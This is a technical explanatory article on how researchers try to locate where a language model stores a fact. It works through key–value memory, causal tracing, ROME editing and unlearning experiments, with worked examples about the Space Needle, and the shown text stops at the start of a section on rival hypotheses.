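# Evidence standards for establishing where a language model stores a fact

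## What a stored fact is, and how a layer can act as a key–value memory

Fact localization is the attempt to find out which of a language model's weights hold a particular piece of knowledge. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that then stay fixed for every prompt. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", such a model will very probably continue with "Seattle". The prompt does not contain the answer, so the answer must come from the weights. Researchers have often claimed that a fact like this is stored in a particular place, such as one layer or a handful of neurons, usually because changing those weights changed the answer. That is weaker evidence than it looks because of how these networks work internally.

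### A fact is a triple and a set of questions

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wrote each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Their Space Needle example is written (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). But a model receives only text, and a single prompt is a poor substitute for a triple because the model might complete one familiar phrase and fail on every rewording.

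Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore attach to each triple all the ways of asking for its object, together with the correct answers and the plausible wrong ones. For each question they take every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the model scores the right one higher. Suppose the wrong candidates are Portland and Paris. If "Where is the Space Needle?" puts Seattle above both, that question scores 1. If "Which city has the Space Needle?" puts Seattle above Paris but below Portland, that one scores ½, and the model's overall score for the fact is 0.75. (In their own experiments they used one wording per question, because the scoring was already expensive.)

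### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives its prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "Needle" may well arrive as "Need" and "le". Each token becomes a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand or more numbers, and this vector then passes through a stack of layers. The layers do not replace it. Each one computes something and adds the result, so that the vector at each token position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. If $r_l$ is the running total at one position after layer $l$, then

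$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \text{attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l$$

The last two terms are what the layer's attention part and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward part) add at that position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll this sum: the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the components so far have added. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Seattle" wins or does not.

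Attention moves information between positions, though in models of this kind each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result back at that position.

At the last token of "The Space Needle", the model has not yet processed "is in downtown", so an MLP layer working there cannot respond to what the prompt asks about the subject. If the layer contributes the city at all, it has to do so along with whatever else it adds for that subject (a tower, American), and a later attention layer has to carry the relevant part to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed roughly this mechanism, with middle MLP layers adding properties of the subject and attention in higher layers copying them to the final position.

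All these vectors are *activations*, which the network computes anew for each prompt, but stored facts are in the weights. Most experiments measure or alter activations, and much of the trouble in this field comes from confusing activations with weights.

### The MLP layer as a lookup

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the layer's neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that one can write the whole operation as a weighted sum (leaving out constant terms):

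$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, its row of the first matrix, and a value $v_i$, its row of the second. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the input points the same way as the key. The function $f$ sets negative matches to zero. So the layer compares its input with every key and adds up the values, each in proportion to its match. (Attention layers have "keys" and "values" too, which are something else.)

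The key–value form follows from algebra, but whether the keys and values mean anything is an empirical question. Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they retrieved the 25 best-matching text fragments from the training data and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, such as fragments ending in "substitutes" or fragments about television shows. The evidence that the values were meaningful was much weaker. In the upper layers, the token a value favoured most was the next word of its key's best-matching fragment in at most about 3.5% of neurons. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but the lower layers showed almost no agreement.

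The paper's most useful result for fact localization is that a layer's output is normally a blend of many values. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, which is hundreds at a time. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's output was not the top token of any single value in it.

Meng and colleagues therefore moved from single neurons to the whole layer. They treat the activations of all the layer's neurons together as one key $k$, and the second matrix $W$ as a *linear associative memory*, a matrix that satisfies $Wk = v$, at least approximately, for many key–value pairs at once. On this reading, the Space Needle's key is a pattern across thousands of neurons at the end of the name, its value is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream there, and the fact is stored in how $W$ maps the key to the value. Work on editing facts mostly uses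 "key" in this whole-pattern sense. It also applies to current models. Many of them have gated MLP layers, which compute the neuron activations as a product of two transformations of the input, but as *MuEdit* (2026) notes, the second matrix still maps those activations linearly to the output.

The simplest recipe for such a matrix, which *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces to Kohonen in 1972, is to multiply each value (as a column) by its key (as a row) and add up the results: $W = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top$. A case with two neurons and two landmarks is small enough to do by hand. Let the Space Needle's key be $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the Colosseum's $(0.8, -0.6)$; both have length 1 and they are at right angles. Let Seattle's value be $(3, 1)$ and Rome's $(1, 3)$, and suppose that the rest of the model produces "Seattle" when the first number is larger and "Rome" when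 the second is. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & -0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.6 & 1.8\\3.0 & -1.0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $W$ by the Space Needle's key gives $2.6 \times 0.6 + 1.8 \times 0.8 = 3$ for the first number and $3.0 \times 0.6 - 1.0 \times 0.8 = 1$ for the second, which is exactly Seattle's value. The Colosseum's key gives $(1, 3)$. Both lookups work, but no entry of $W$ belongs to Seattle alone. For example, the top-left entry, 2.6, is the sum of 1.8 from the Space Needle and 0.8 from the Colosseum.

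Real keys are rarely at right angles. If we move the Colosseum's key to $(1, 0)$, it overlaps with the Space Needle's by 0.6. After we rebuild $W$ the same way, the Space Needle's key retrieves its own value plus 0.6 of Rome's, for a total of $(3.6, 2.8)$. The answer is still Seattle, but the first number now leads the second by 0.8 instead of 2. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the fact's own contribution the signal and the rest cross-talk. A better choice of $W$ can cancel the cross-talk completely here, because there are only two keys in two dimensions. With more keys than neurons, it is generally impossible to retrieve every value exactly.

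A layer can store a fact without recalling its value exactly. Garcia and colleagues define a layer as storing a set of facts if, for each key, the output matches the right value better than any other value, and they call the size of that lead the margin. They found that inside a transformer the margin must be well above zero for accurate recall, because attention delivers slightly noisy keys. Tolerating some cross-talk lets a layer store many more associations. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) puts the capacity of a $d \times d$ matrix at the number of associations $p$ for which $p \log p / d^2 = 1/2$. Taken at face value, this gives roughly 46,500 associations for $d = 1000$, whereas only 1,000 keys could be at right angles to one another.

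### Superposition

Interpretability researchers call this packing superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word for a network that represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the networks represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

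The reason is that overlap does harm only when the overlapping features matter at the same moment, and rare features seldom do. There is also plenty of room, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Facts about landmarks look like ideal candidates for overlap, since hardly any text mentions the Space Needle, and its name and the Colosseum's end in different tokens.

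So a fact can be a pattern over many neurons, each of which also takes part in many other facts, rather than having a neuron of its own. Capacity results support this. According to Garcia and colleagues, models that give each fact its own neurons store fewer facts per weight than real language models appear to. Barez and colleagues rightly add that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common, but they can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each thing its own. This caveat changes little for localization, because the two-landmark matrix above has as many neurons as facts and no superposition, yet every entry still mixes both facts.

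A fact also need not have its own layer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied two models of about eight billion weights and found that, for most facts, several layers had to process the subject before the answer became available.

### Ablation, activation patching and control sites

Ablation means switching off part of a model to see what it can no longer do. To test whether some neurons matter for the Space Needle, one sets their activations to zero and checks whether the model still answers "Seattle". In the right-angled version of the two-landmark matrix, switching off the second neuron changes the Space Needle's output to $(1.56, 1.8)$, so the model answers "Rome", while it still places the Colosseum in Rome. Switching off the first neuron changes neither answer. These results wrongly suggest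 that the second neuron stores the Space Needle fact and the first stores nothing. The replacement value matters as well. Zero is an arbitrary number and can push a network into states that it never reaches in normal use, so many researchers substitute the neuron's average activation over a set of prompts, or its activation on some other prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these substitutes delete only what *varies* across the chosen prompts. An average over prompts about Seattle landmarks, for example, still contains Seattle.

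Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in the city of". In this second run, the experimenter overwrites one MLP layer's output at the last token of "Colosseum" with the saved output from the last token of "Needle". The remaining layers compute as usual, and the experimenter measures how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Seattle", repeating the test for every layer. The results depend on how the two prompts differ, so changing the landmark reveals components that deal with the landmark, while giving the same sentence in English and Italian reveals components that deal with language. *Causal tracing*,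 the version that Meng and colleagues used, adds noise to the subject's tokens in the second run instead of naming another landmark.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from the Space Needle run into the Colosseum run tests whether they are *sufficient* to produce "Seattle". Copying from the Colosseum run into the Space Needle run tests whether the overwritten activations were *necessary*. If two layers each supply the city independently, neither is necessary, and overwriting one doesn't change the answer. If the model needs both layers together, neither is sufficient, and restoring only one doesn't produce "Seattle". An experimenter who tests a single component in a single direction can therefore miss a site that contributes to the answer.

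Either kind of test needs a control site, which is a site of the same size and kind, chosen at random or for a different fact, on which one runs the identical test. Suppose that switching off fifty neurons cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 80% to 30%. Switching off fifty other neurons might do the same, so only the difference between the two results counts in favour of the original site. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a network that solves Sudoku and maze puzzles, and found many task variables that a simple classifier could read from its activations. Removing the directions that the classifier had used did about as much damage as removing random ones.

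### Answering, presence and supply

A sentence like "the model has the fact in layer 15" can mean that the model answers correctly, that its activations at that layer contain the information, or that the weights of that layer supply it, and in practice one of these can be true when another is false.

A model can say that the Space Needle is in Seattle without having stored anything about it, most obviously when the prompt mentions Seattle a few lines earlier. A model can also contain the information but fail to produce the answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to judge whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any method based on the models' output probabilities, with an average relative improvement of 40% (57% for Gemma,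 only 14% for Llama). On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A model also does not necessarily use the information present in its activations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the objects' positions, but patching those positions no longer affected the model's output. In the middle layers, patching changed the output even though a probe could recover little of the count. Finding "Seattle" in an activation with a probe therefore shows only that the word can be recovered from that activation.

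A model may use information that is present in one component but stored in another. Imagine an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) that copies the city from the end of the landmark's name to the end of the prompt. Patching its output restores "Seattle" and switching the head off removes it, so the head passes both tests. But it would also copy "Rome" for the Colosseum, and nothing in its weights connects the Space Needle with any city. These tests therefore don't establish a *storage claim*, which is the claim that a named set of weights, the *site*, holds the information linking subject to object and that the model uses it.

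In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap by transplanting weights, whereas earlier work had transplanted activations. They took two models of the same design, one of them further trained to follow instructions, and copied weights from the trained model into the other one component at a time, keeping the prompt fixed. The components whose weights transferred the ability were mostly in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers mainly gathered and passed on what those components supplied. They studied instruction-following rather than facts, and their method needs a pair of models that differ in the ability under study. For the Space Needle, a natural pair would be one model before and after it learned where the tower is.

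## Why a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored

A successful edit is weak evidence that a layer stores a fact, because an edit can succeed at a layer that holds nothing about the fact. The best-known evidence that a language model keeps its facts in particular layers comes from Meng and colleagues, and it relies partly on such an edit. In 2022 they argued that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts about a subject in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They found those layers with causal tracing, then edited the weights of one of them. The edit changed the model's answers, and they took this as confirmation that the layer stores facts.

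### Causal tracing

Causal tracing takes three runs of the model on the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the experimenter records every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restoration run, the prompt is equally noisy, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its clean value. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" over the corrupted run is the *indirect effect* of that activation.

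Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of indirect effects. Across 1,000 facts, noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token had the largest effect at layer 15, where it recovered 8.7 percentage points. This is weak evidence about layer 15 itself, because the residual stream there includes everything earlier layers added.

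Meng and colleagues therefore also restored the outputs of MLP layers on their own. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, a fifth of the model. A result plotted at layer 17, for example, comes from restoring layers 13 to 22. Restoring ten MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points at the last subject token, compared with 1.6 for attention. In a further test, they restored the residual stream at an early layer but froze the later MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. The early restoration then lost its effect, which did not happen when they froze attention instead.

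Meng and colleagues based their account of recall on these results. They also conjectured that any layer in the middle range could store any fact equally well.

The layer to which a fact is traced can depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Space Needle's city in GPT-2 XL to layer 18 with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown", and to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three wordings of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower led to layers 12, 16 and 20. These are only a few examples, and the layers all fall in the same broad region, but results that vary with wording are a poor basis for naming one layer.

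### The rank-one edit

Tracing alters activations, so Meng and colleagues needed another experiment to connect their result to weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), rewrites one association in the second matrix $W$ of a chosen MLP layer. Suppose we want the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris.

We first need the key $k_*$. We run the model on "Space Needle" after each of 50 random openings and average the layer's neuron activations at the last token. Next we need the value $v_*$. Leaving the weights alone, we search by gradient descent for a vector that makes the model continue with "Paris" when we put it in place of the layer's output at that token. (A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that it stays a tower.) Then we change the matrix:

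$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The change is rank one, meaning that it is a column times a row. $C$ equals $KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are a sample of the keys the layer receives on Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, and the factor $C^{-1}$ keeps that number small for keys the layer commonly receives. If $W$ was the least-squares solution for its old associations, no matrix that maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ disturbs them less than $\hat W$ does.

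ROME works well by its own measures. Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model preferred the new object to the old one on 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of rewordings. For other subjects with the same true object, such as other landmarks in Seattle, it preferred the true object 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits were most successful at the last subject token, and they generalized best to rewordings at layer 18, close to the peak of the traces. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

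But no step of ROME depends on where the old fact is stored. The search for $v_*$ runs through the whole model, including any other layers that contribute to "Seattle", and can end on any vector that makes the model output "Paris". If the old fact comes from another layer, the search can find a vector that outweighs it. If any middle layer could store any fact, as "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" conjectures, then a successful edit at layer 18 cannot show that the original fact was stored there.

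### A counterexample with two matrices

Suppose that two matrices read the same key and the model adds their outputs, as it adds the outputs of two MLP layers in the residual stream. (In a real model, the later layer would receive a slightly different input.) The model answers "Seattle" if the first number of the sum is larger and "Paris" if the second is. Let the Space Needle's key be $k = (0.6, 0.8)$ as before, and give Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, the key $q = (0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to it. We start with

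$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1.4 & 0.2\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $W_1k = (1, 0)$ and $W_1q = (1, 0)$, so the model places both landmarks in Seattle, and everything it has on either is in $W_1$. Now we edit $W_2$ so that it maps $k$ to $(-1, 1)$. Because the two keys have length 1 and are at right angles, $C$ is the identity matrix and ROME's formula reduces to

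$$\hat W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.6 & -0.8\\0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The Space Needle's output is now $(1, 0) + (-1, 1) = (0, 1)$, which means Paris. Pike Place Market's is $(1, 0) + (0, 0) = (1, 0)$, which still means Seattle. The edit changes the Space Needle's answer, works for every rewording that produces the same key, and leaves Pike Place Market's answer alone. But $W_2$ was zero before the edit, so it stored nothing, and $W_1$ hasn't changed. If we set $W_2$ back to zero, "Seattle" returns. Editing $W_1$ would have given the same two answers, so they don't show which matrix held the fact.

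In real models, too, the old fact often survives. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask to undo thousands of different edits. The mask sets a fixed set of positions in the edited matrix to zero. In GPT-2 XL, a mask covering 10% of the matrix made the model prefer the original object again for 82% of the ROME edits held out of the mask's training. Across three models and two editing methods, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. One mask can hardly have supplied the right answers for facts it wasn't trained on, so the model must still have had them. They may have survived in other layers, or in the edited matrix itself, since ROME adds an update to $W$ rather than replacing it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

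Holmov and colleagues also found that in GPT-2 XL the edited layer promoted the new answer about 35 times as strongly as it normally promoted the original one, and that later attention layers amplified this signal. The edit seems to overpower the original fact rather than overwrite it. An example from Benz and colleagues is consistent with this. They converted the residual stream at each layer into a ranking of next words for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the original GPT-2 XL, "South" reached the top of the ranking only at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was at the top by layer 24.

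### Editing success and tracing, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts, but the two methods' results can agree on average even when they differ for individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completes correctly, they measured two quantities at nine of its 28 layers.

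The first was the tracing effect, the fraction of the probability lost to noise that restoration recovers. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. In one of their examples, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% for the Space Needle, and noise reduces this to 0.1%. Restoring it to 46.2% would give an effect of 0.5. The second was the rewrite score, the rise in the false object's probability after an edit divided by the largest possible rise.

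If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, a fact with a strong tracing effect at some layer should be easier to edit there. Hase and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) between tracing effect and rewrite score at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and correlations close to zero at most other layers. When they used regression to predict the rewrite score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

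ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had very little variation to explain. No attention layer follows the last layer, so an edit made there at the end of the subject's name cannot reach the end of the prompt. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from that one layer. However, tracing did little better on rewordings of the prompt, where the scores had more room to vary. There, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this by only 2.4 points.

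The uniformly high scores matter more for the storage claim than the correlation does. A result supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, as a rough illustration based on those averages, that an edit succeeds 99% of the time at a layer that stores the fact and 96% of the time at one that does not. A success then multiplies the odds that the layer stores the fact by 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03. Someone who thought this was 50% likely before the edit should think it 50.8% likely afterward.

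Perhaps inserting a false fact is just the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues tried four others:

- *Tracing Reversal* makes the model answer the clean prompt as it had answered the noisy one.
- *Fact Erasure* lowers the probability of "Seattle".
- *Fact Amplification* raises it.
- *Fact Forcing* makes the model answer "Seattle" although noise obscures the subject, so it has the same input and the same goal as causal tracing.

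They also added three editing methods. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads the change over several layers. The other two fine-tune either one layer or five, with a cap on how far each weight can move. The table gives the share of variance in the rewrite score that the regressions explained for ROME and for five-layer fine-tuning.

| Type of edit | ROME: layer only | ROME: layer and tracing | Fine-tuning: layer only | Fine-tuning: layer and tracing |
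|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a false fact | 94.7% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Tracing Reversal | 29.4% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Fact Erasure | 85.7% | 85.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Fact Amplification | 88.0% | 88.0% | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact Forcing | 42.2% | 42.5% | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The erasure row is the most surprising, because one would expect erasing a fact to require changing the weights that store it. The largest gain from tracing in any combination was 3.2 points, for Fact Forcing with five-layer fine-tuning.

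The pattern also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where edits to other layers should have been least likely to succeed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that found the same in other models. Hase and colleagues suggested an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Redundant paths through the network may also contribute to the mismatch.

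### Edits at random sites

A whole layer is a large site, so it may be unsurprising that an edit can succeed in almost any layer. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested much smaller sites, although for a behaviour and not a fact. The behaviour was truthfully answering 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B to separate true from false answers, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

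The first edit took the average difference between each selected head's activations on true and false answers and added it to that head's output. The model's answers became more truthful while remaining informative. The same edit on random sets of 16 heads often had no noticeable effect, and the difference was highly significant ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). With the random heads as controls, this would be good evidence of localization by ordinary standards.

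Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each site. They trained a small update, confined to the chosen heads, to make true answers more probable than false ones. At the 16 selected heads, this worked about as well as training all heads in the same way, but it often worked just as well at the random heads. Finally, they tried 24 random heads one at a time and found 5 that matched the results of training all heads, though none of the 5 had an accurate probe.

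The first comparison was misleading because the choice of heads and the edit came from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe probably also received a poor edit. A control site is a fair comparison only if it gets as good an edit as the favoured site. (Truthfulness is a broad tendency and may be easier to shift from many places than a single fact, so these numbers do not carry straight over to the Space Needle.)

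Several methods for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, first locate the knowledge and then remove it only there. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested three of these methods on two models, with seven and eight billion weights, that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The task was to forget 10% of the questions and answers and keep the rest. Each method selected the 10% of MLP value vectors (the $v_i$ of single neurons) that it rated most relevant. In both models, selecting 10% of the vectors at random gave a better trade-off between forgetting and keeping.

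This could simply mean that the three methods are bad at finding the site. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they chose the site themselves. They first trained each model on the 90% to be kept, with all weights free to change. Then they taught it the remaining 10% while allowing only a random tenth of the value vectors to change, so whatever the model learned about those authors had to be stored there. Finally, they tried to remove this knowledge by changing either those same vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of success, changing the true site never worked significantly better than changing the random set (every $p$-value was above 0.3).

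Five runs per condition could easily miss a small advantage for the true site, and a fact learned under such restrictions may not resemble one learned in ordinary training. But if removal works equally well at a random site when the experimenter knows the true one, successful removal can hardly identify the site when nobody knows it. The two-matrix example shows how removal can work at the wrong site, because training $W_2$ to cancel $W_1$ makes the answer disappear without removing anything from $W_1$.

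### What an edit does establish

None of these experiments refutes the claim that middle MLP layers store facts. Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing measures where activations carry information about the answer, while editing measures where changing the weights can alter it. If so, the experiments don't weaken the tracing results, and a successful edit adds little to them. The small gain in Fact Forcing fits this reading, because editing there used the same noisy input as tracing.

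Tracing and editing also point to the same broad region. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two ordinary language models with two that fill in masked words in a flexible order. In all four, tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, and edits worked best in roughly the same place. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose their edit layers by trial.

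Some of this agreement would arise wherever the facts were stored. In a model that processes text from left to right, an edit before the last token of the subject's name would also affect other names that begin the same way. Activations after the name depend more on how the question continues. The last token of the name is therefore a good place to edit even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

A successful edit shows that the site can control the answer. The site's input must identify the subject well enough for the edit to single it out, and its output must affect the prediction. Any site that stores the fact and supplies it to the model must meet both conditions, so a successful edit can support a storage claim. A successful edit is also enough for someone who only wants a different answer to the same question, although edits often fail to carry over to questions that combine the edited fact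 with another one.

Location may matter more for whether a change lasts. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, trained models to memorize details about invented people in preselected weights. Leading unlearning methods suppressed the details in the models' outputs but targeted those weights very imprecisely, and attacks could bring the details back. Restricting a simple method to the preselected weights made the removal much more resistant to such attacks. Lee and colleagues had judged forgetting by the models' outputs, which may be why they saw no advantage for the true site. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, likewise found that the robustness of edits and unlearning depends strongly on how one chooses the components to change. An edit is therefore better evidence about location if the experimenter also tries to recover the old answer, and makes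 the same attempt after an equally successful edit at a control site.

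## Stating the storage claim precisely enough to test

The sentence "layer 15 stores the Space Needle fact" leaves open which questions count as asking for the fact, how much of the layer is involved, and what result would show that the sentence is false. Such wording is common. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the language of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and judged that readers could take roughly half as stronger than the evidence. "Stores" was one of their examples. Tracing and editing show that changing a component changes the answer, whereas "stores" suggests that the component itself holds the fact. (The count is rough. Language models did the rating under human oversight, and when seven models repeated it with a fixed prompt, the share ranged from 34% to 66%.)

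### Three senses of "localized"

Researchers who call a piece of knowledge localized may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

- *Representational localization* means that a few units, such as some neurons or one direction in a layer's activations, are enough to read the fact from. The evidence is a probe that sees only those units and still recovers the answer on new questions. To show that the information is concentrated there, and not just present there, the probe must also beat probes on other sets of the same size.
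- *Causal localization* means that intervening on a few units changes the model's answers about the fact in a specified way, without damaging the model generally. The evidence comes from ablation and activation patching, and the experimenter has to say whether it concerns necessity, sufficiency or both.
- *Editable localization* means that an update confined to a small region of the weights can change the fact and leave others alone. The evidence is a successful edit there, together with equally well-tuned edits of the same size in other regions.

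None of these implies another. In the image models that count objects, patching changed the output at different layers from those where a probe could read the count. In the two-matrix counterexample, the matrix $W_2$ was easy to edit even though it contained only zeros.

A site can pass all three tests and store nothing. For example, an MLP layer might pass them if it only amplified the city that an earlier layer had supplied. A storage claim therefore needs evidence beyond the three kinds of localization.

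### A template for the claim

The table below gives the parts of a testable storage claim and fills them in for a fact about the Space Needle. OLMo-3-7B is convenient because its developers have published checkpoints from throughout its training. The choice of layer 12 and all the numbers are invented.

| Part of the claim | Space Needle example |
|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | OLMo-3-7B at the end of pretraining |
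| Questions that define the fact | Twenty wordings that ask for the city: sentences to complete, open questions, multiple choice, and statements to judge true or false. Ten serve to find the site and ten to test it. Questions that name Seattle and ask for the tower do not count. |
| Kind of unit | A rank-one part of an MLP layer's second matrix |
| Size budget | One such part, in layer 12 |
| Control sites | The corresponding part for the Space Needle in every other layer, and for 50 other landmarks in layer 12 |
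| Refuting result | After removal of the part, the model's score for the fact on the test wordings stays above 0.8, or falls no further than it does for one control in twenty |

The full claim is that this part supplies the city when the model answers these questions, and that no other part of the same size does. The score is the share of right–wrong pairs that the model ranks correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

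The site may depend on the set of questions used to find it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, argue that the usual assumption that each fact is stored in a few neurons may be too rigid, and propose tying the neurons to the query instead. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, ask for each fact in several formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. They look for sites that are necessary, sufficient and specific. A site is specific if removing it or restoring its activations affects neither other facts nor the same fact in other formats. For each format, they use five wordings to find the site and two new ones to test it. A claim about the fact as a whole needs a different kind of specificity, in which these operations still spare other facts but affect this fact in every format.

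An experimenter should fix every part of the storage claim before seeing the results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared about 7,600 defensible ways of analysing one model's behaviour on one task. 48% attributed the behaviour to early layers and 44% to late ones. Each analysis also gave a rough size for the group of components responsible, and two analyses picked at random differed on layer, size or both 73% of the time. With so many analyses to choose from, someone who expects to find a fact in the early layers can usually find one that supports that expectation.

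Control sites need to be chosen with the same care. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether a model that explains its answer draws on the real cause of that answer. The cause was a planted sentence saying that an expert favoured a certain wrong option, which made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh searched the activations for directions that encoded which option the sentence had named. In the strongest case, intervening on such a direction had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random direction of matched geometry. But when the search was repeated with scrambled labels, the resulting direction produced 61 to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect came from the search procedure and not from the planted sentence. For this reason, the controls in the Space Needle example are parts that the same procedure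 finds for other landmarks and in other layers. Random rank-one matrices would be too weak a comparison. Eftekharizadeh also recommends measuring how large a change each intervention makes, since two directions of equal length can produce changes of different sizes.

Eftekharizadeh holds that a failed test normally shows only that a claim is "not established", because the model might use the information by a route that the test missed. This is right for a broad claim such as "the model keeps this fact in some small site". The template's claim, that one particular part alone supplies the city, is narrower. If the experimenter really has removed that part and the model still answers "Seattle", the claim is false, though a related claim may be true.

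### The rival hypotheses

Suppose that the chosen site, $S$, passes a test. Five hypotheses could explain why.

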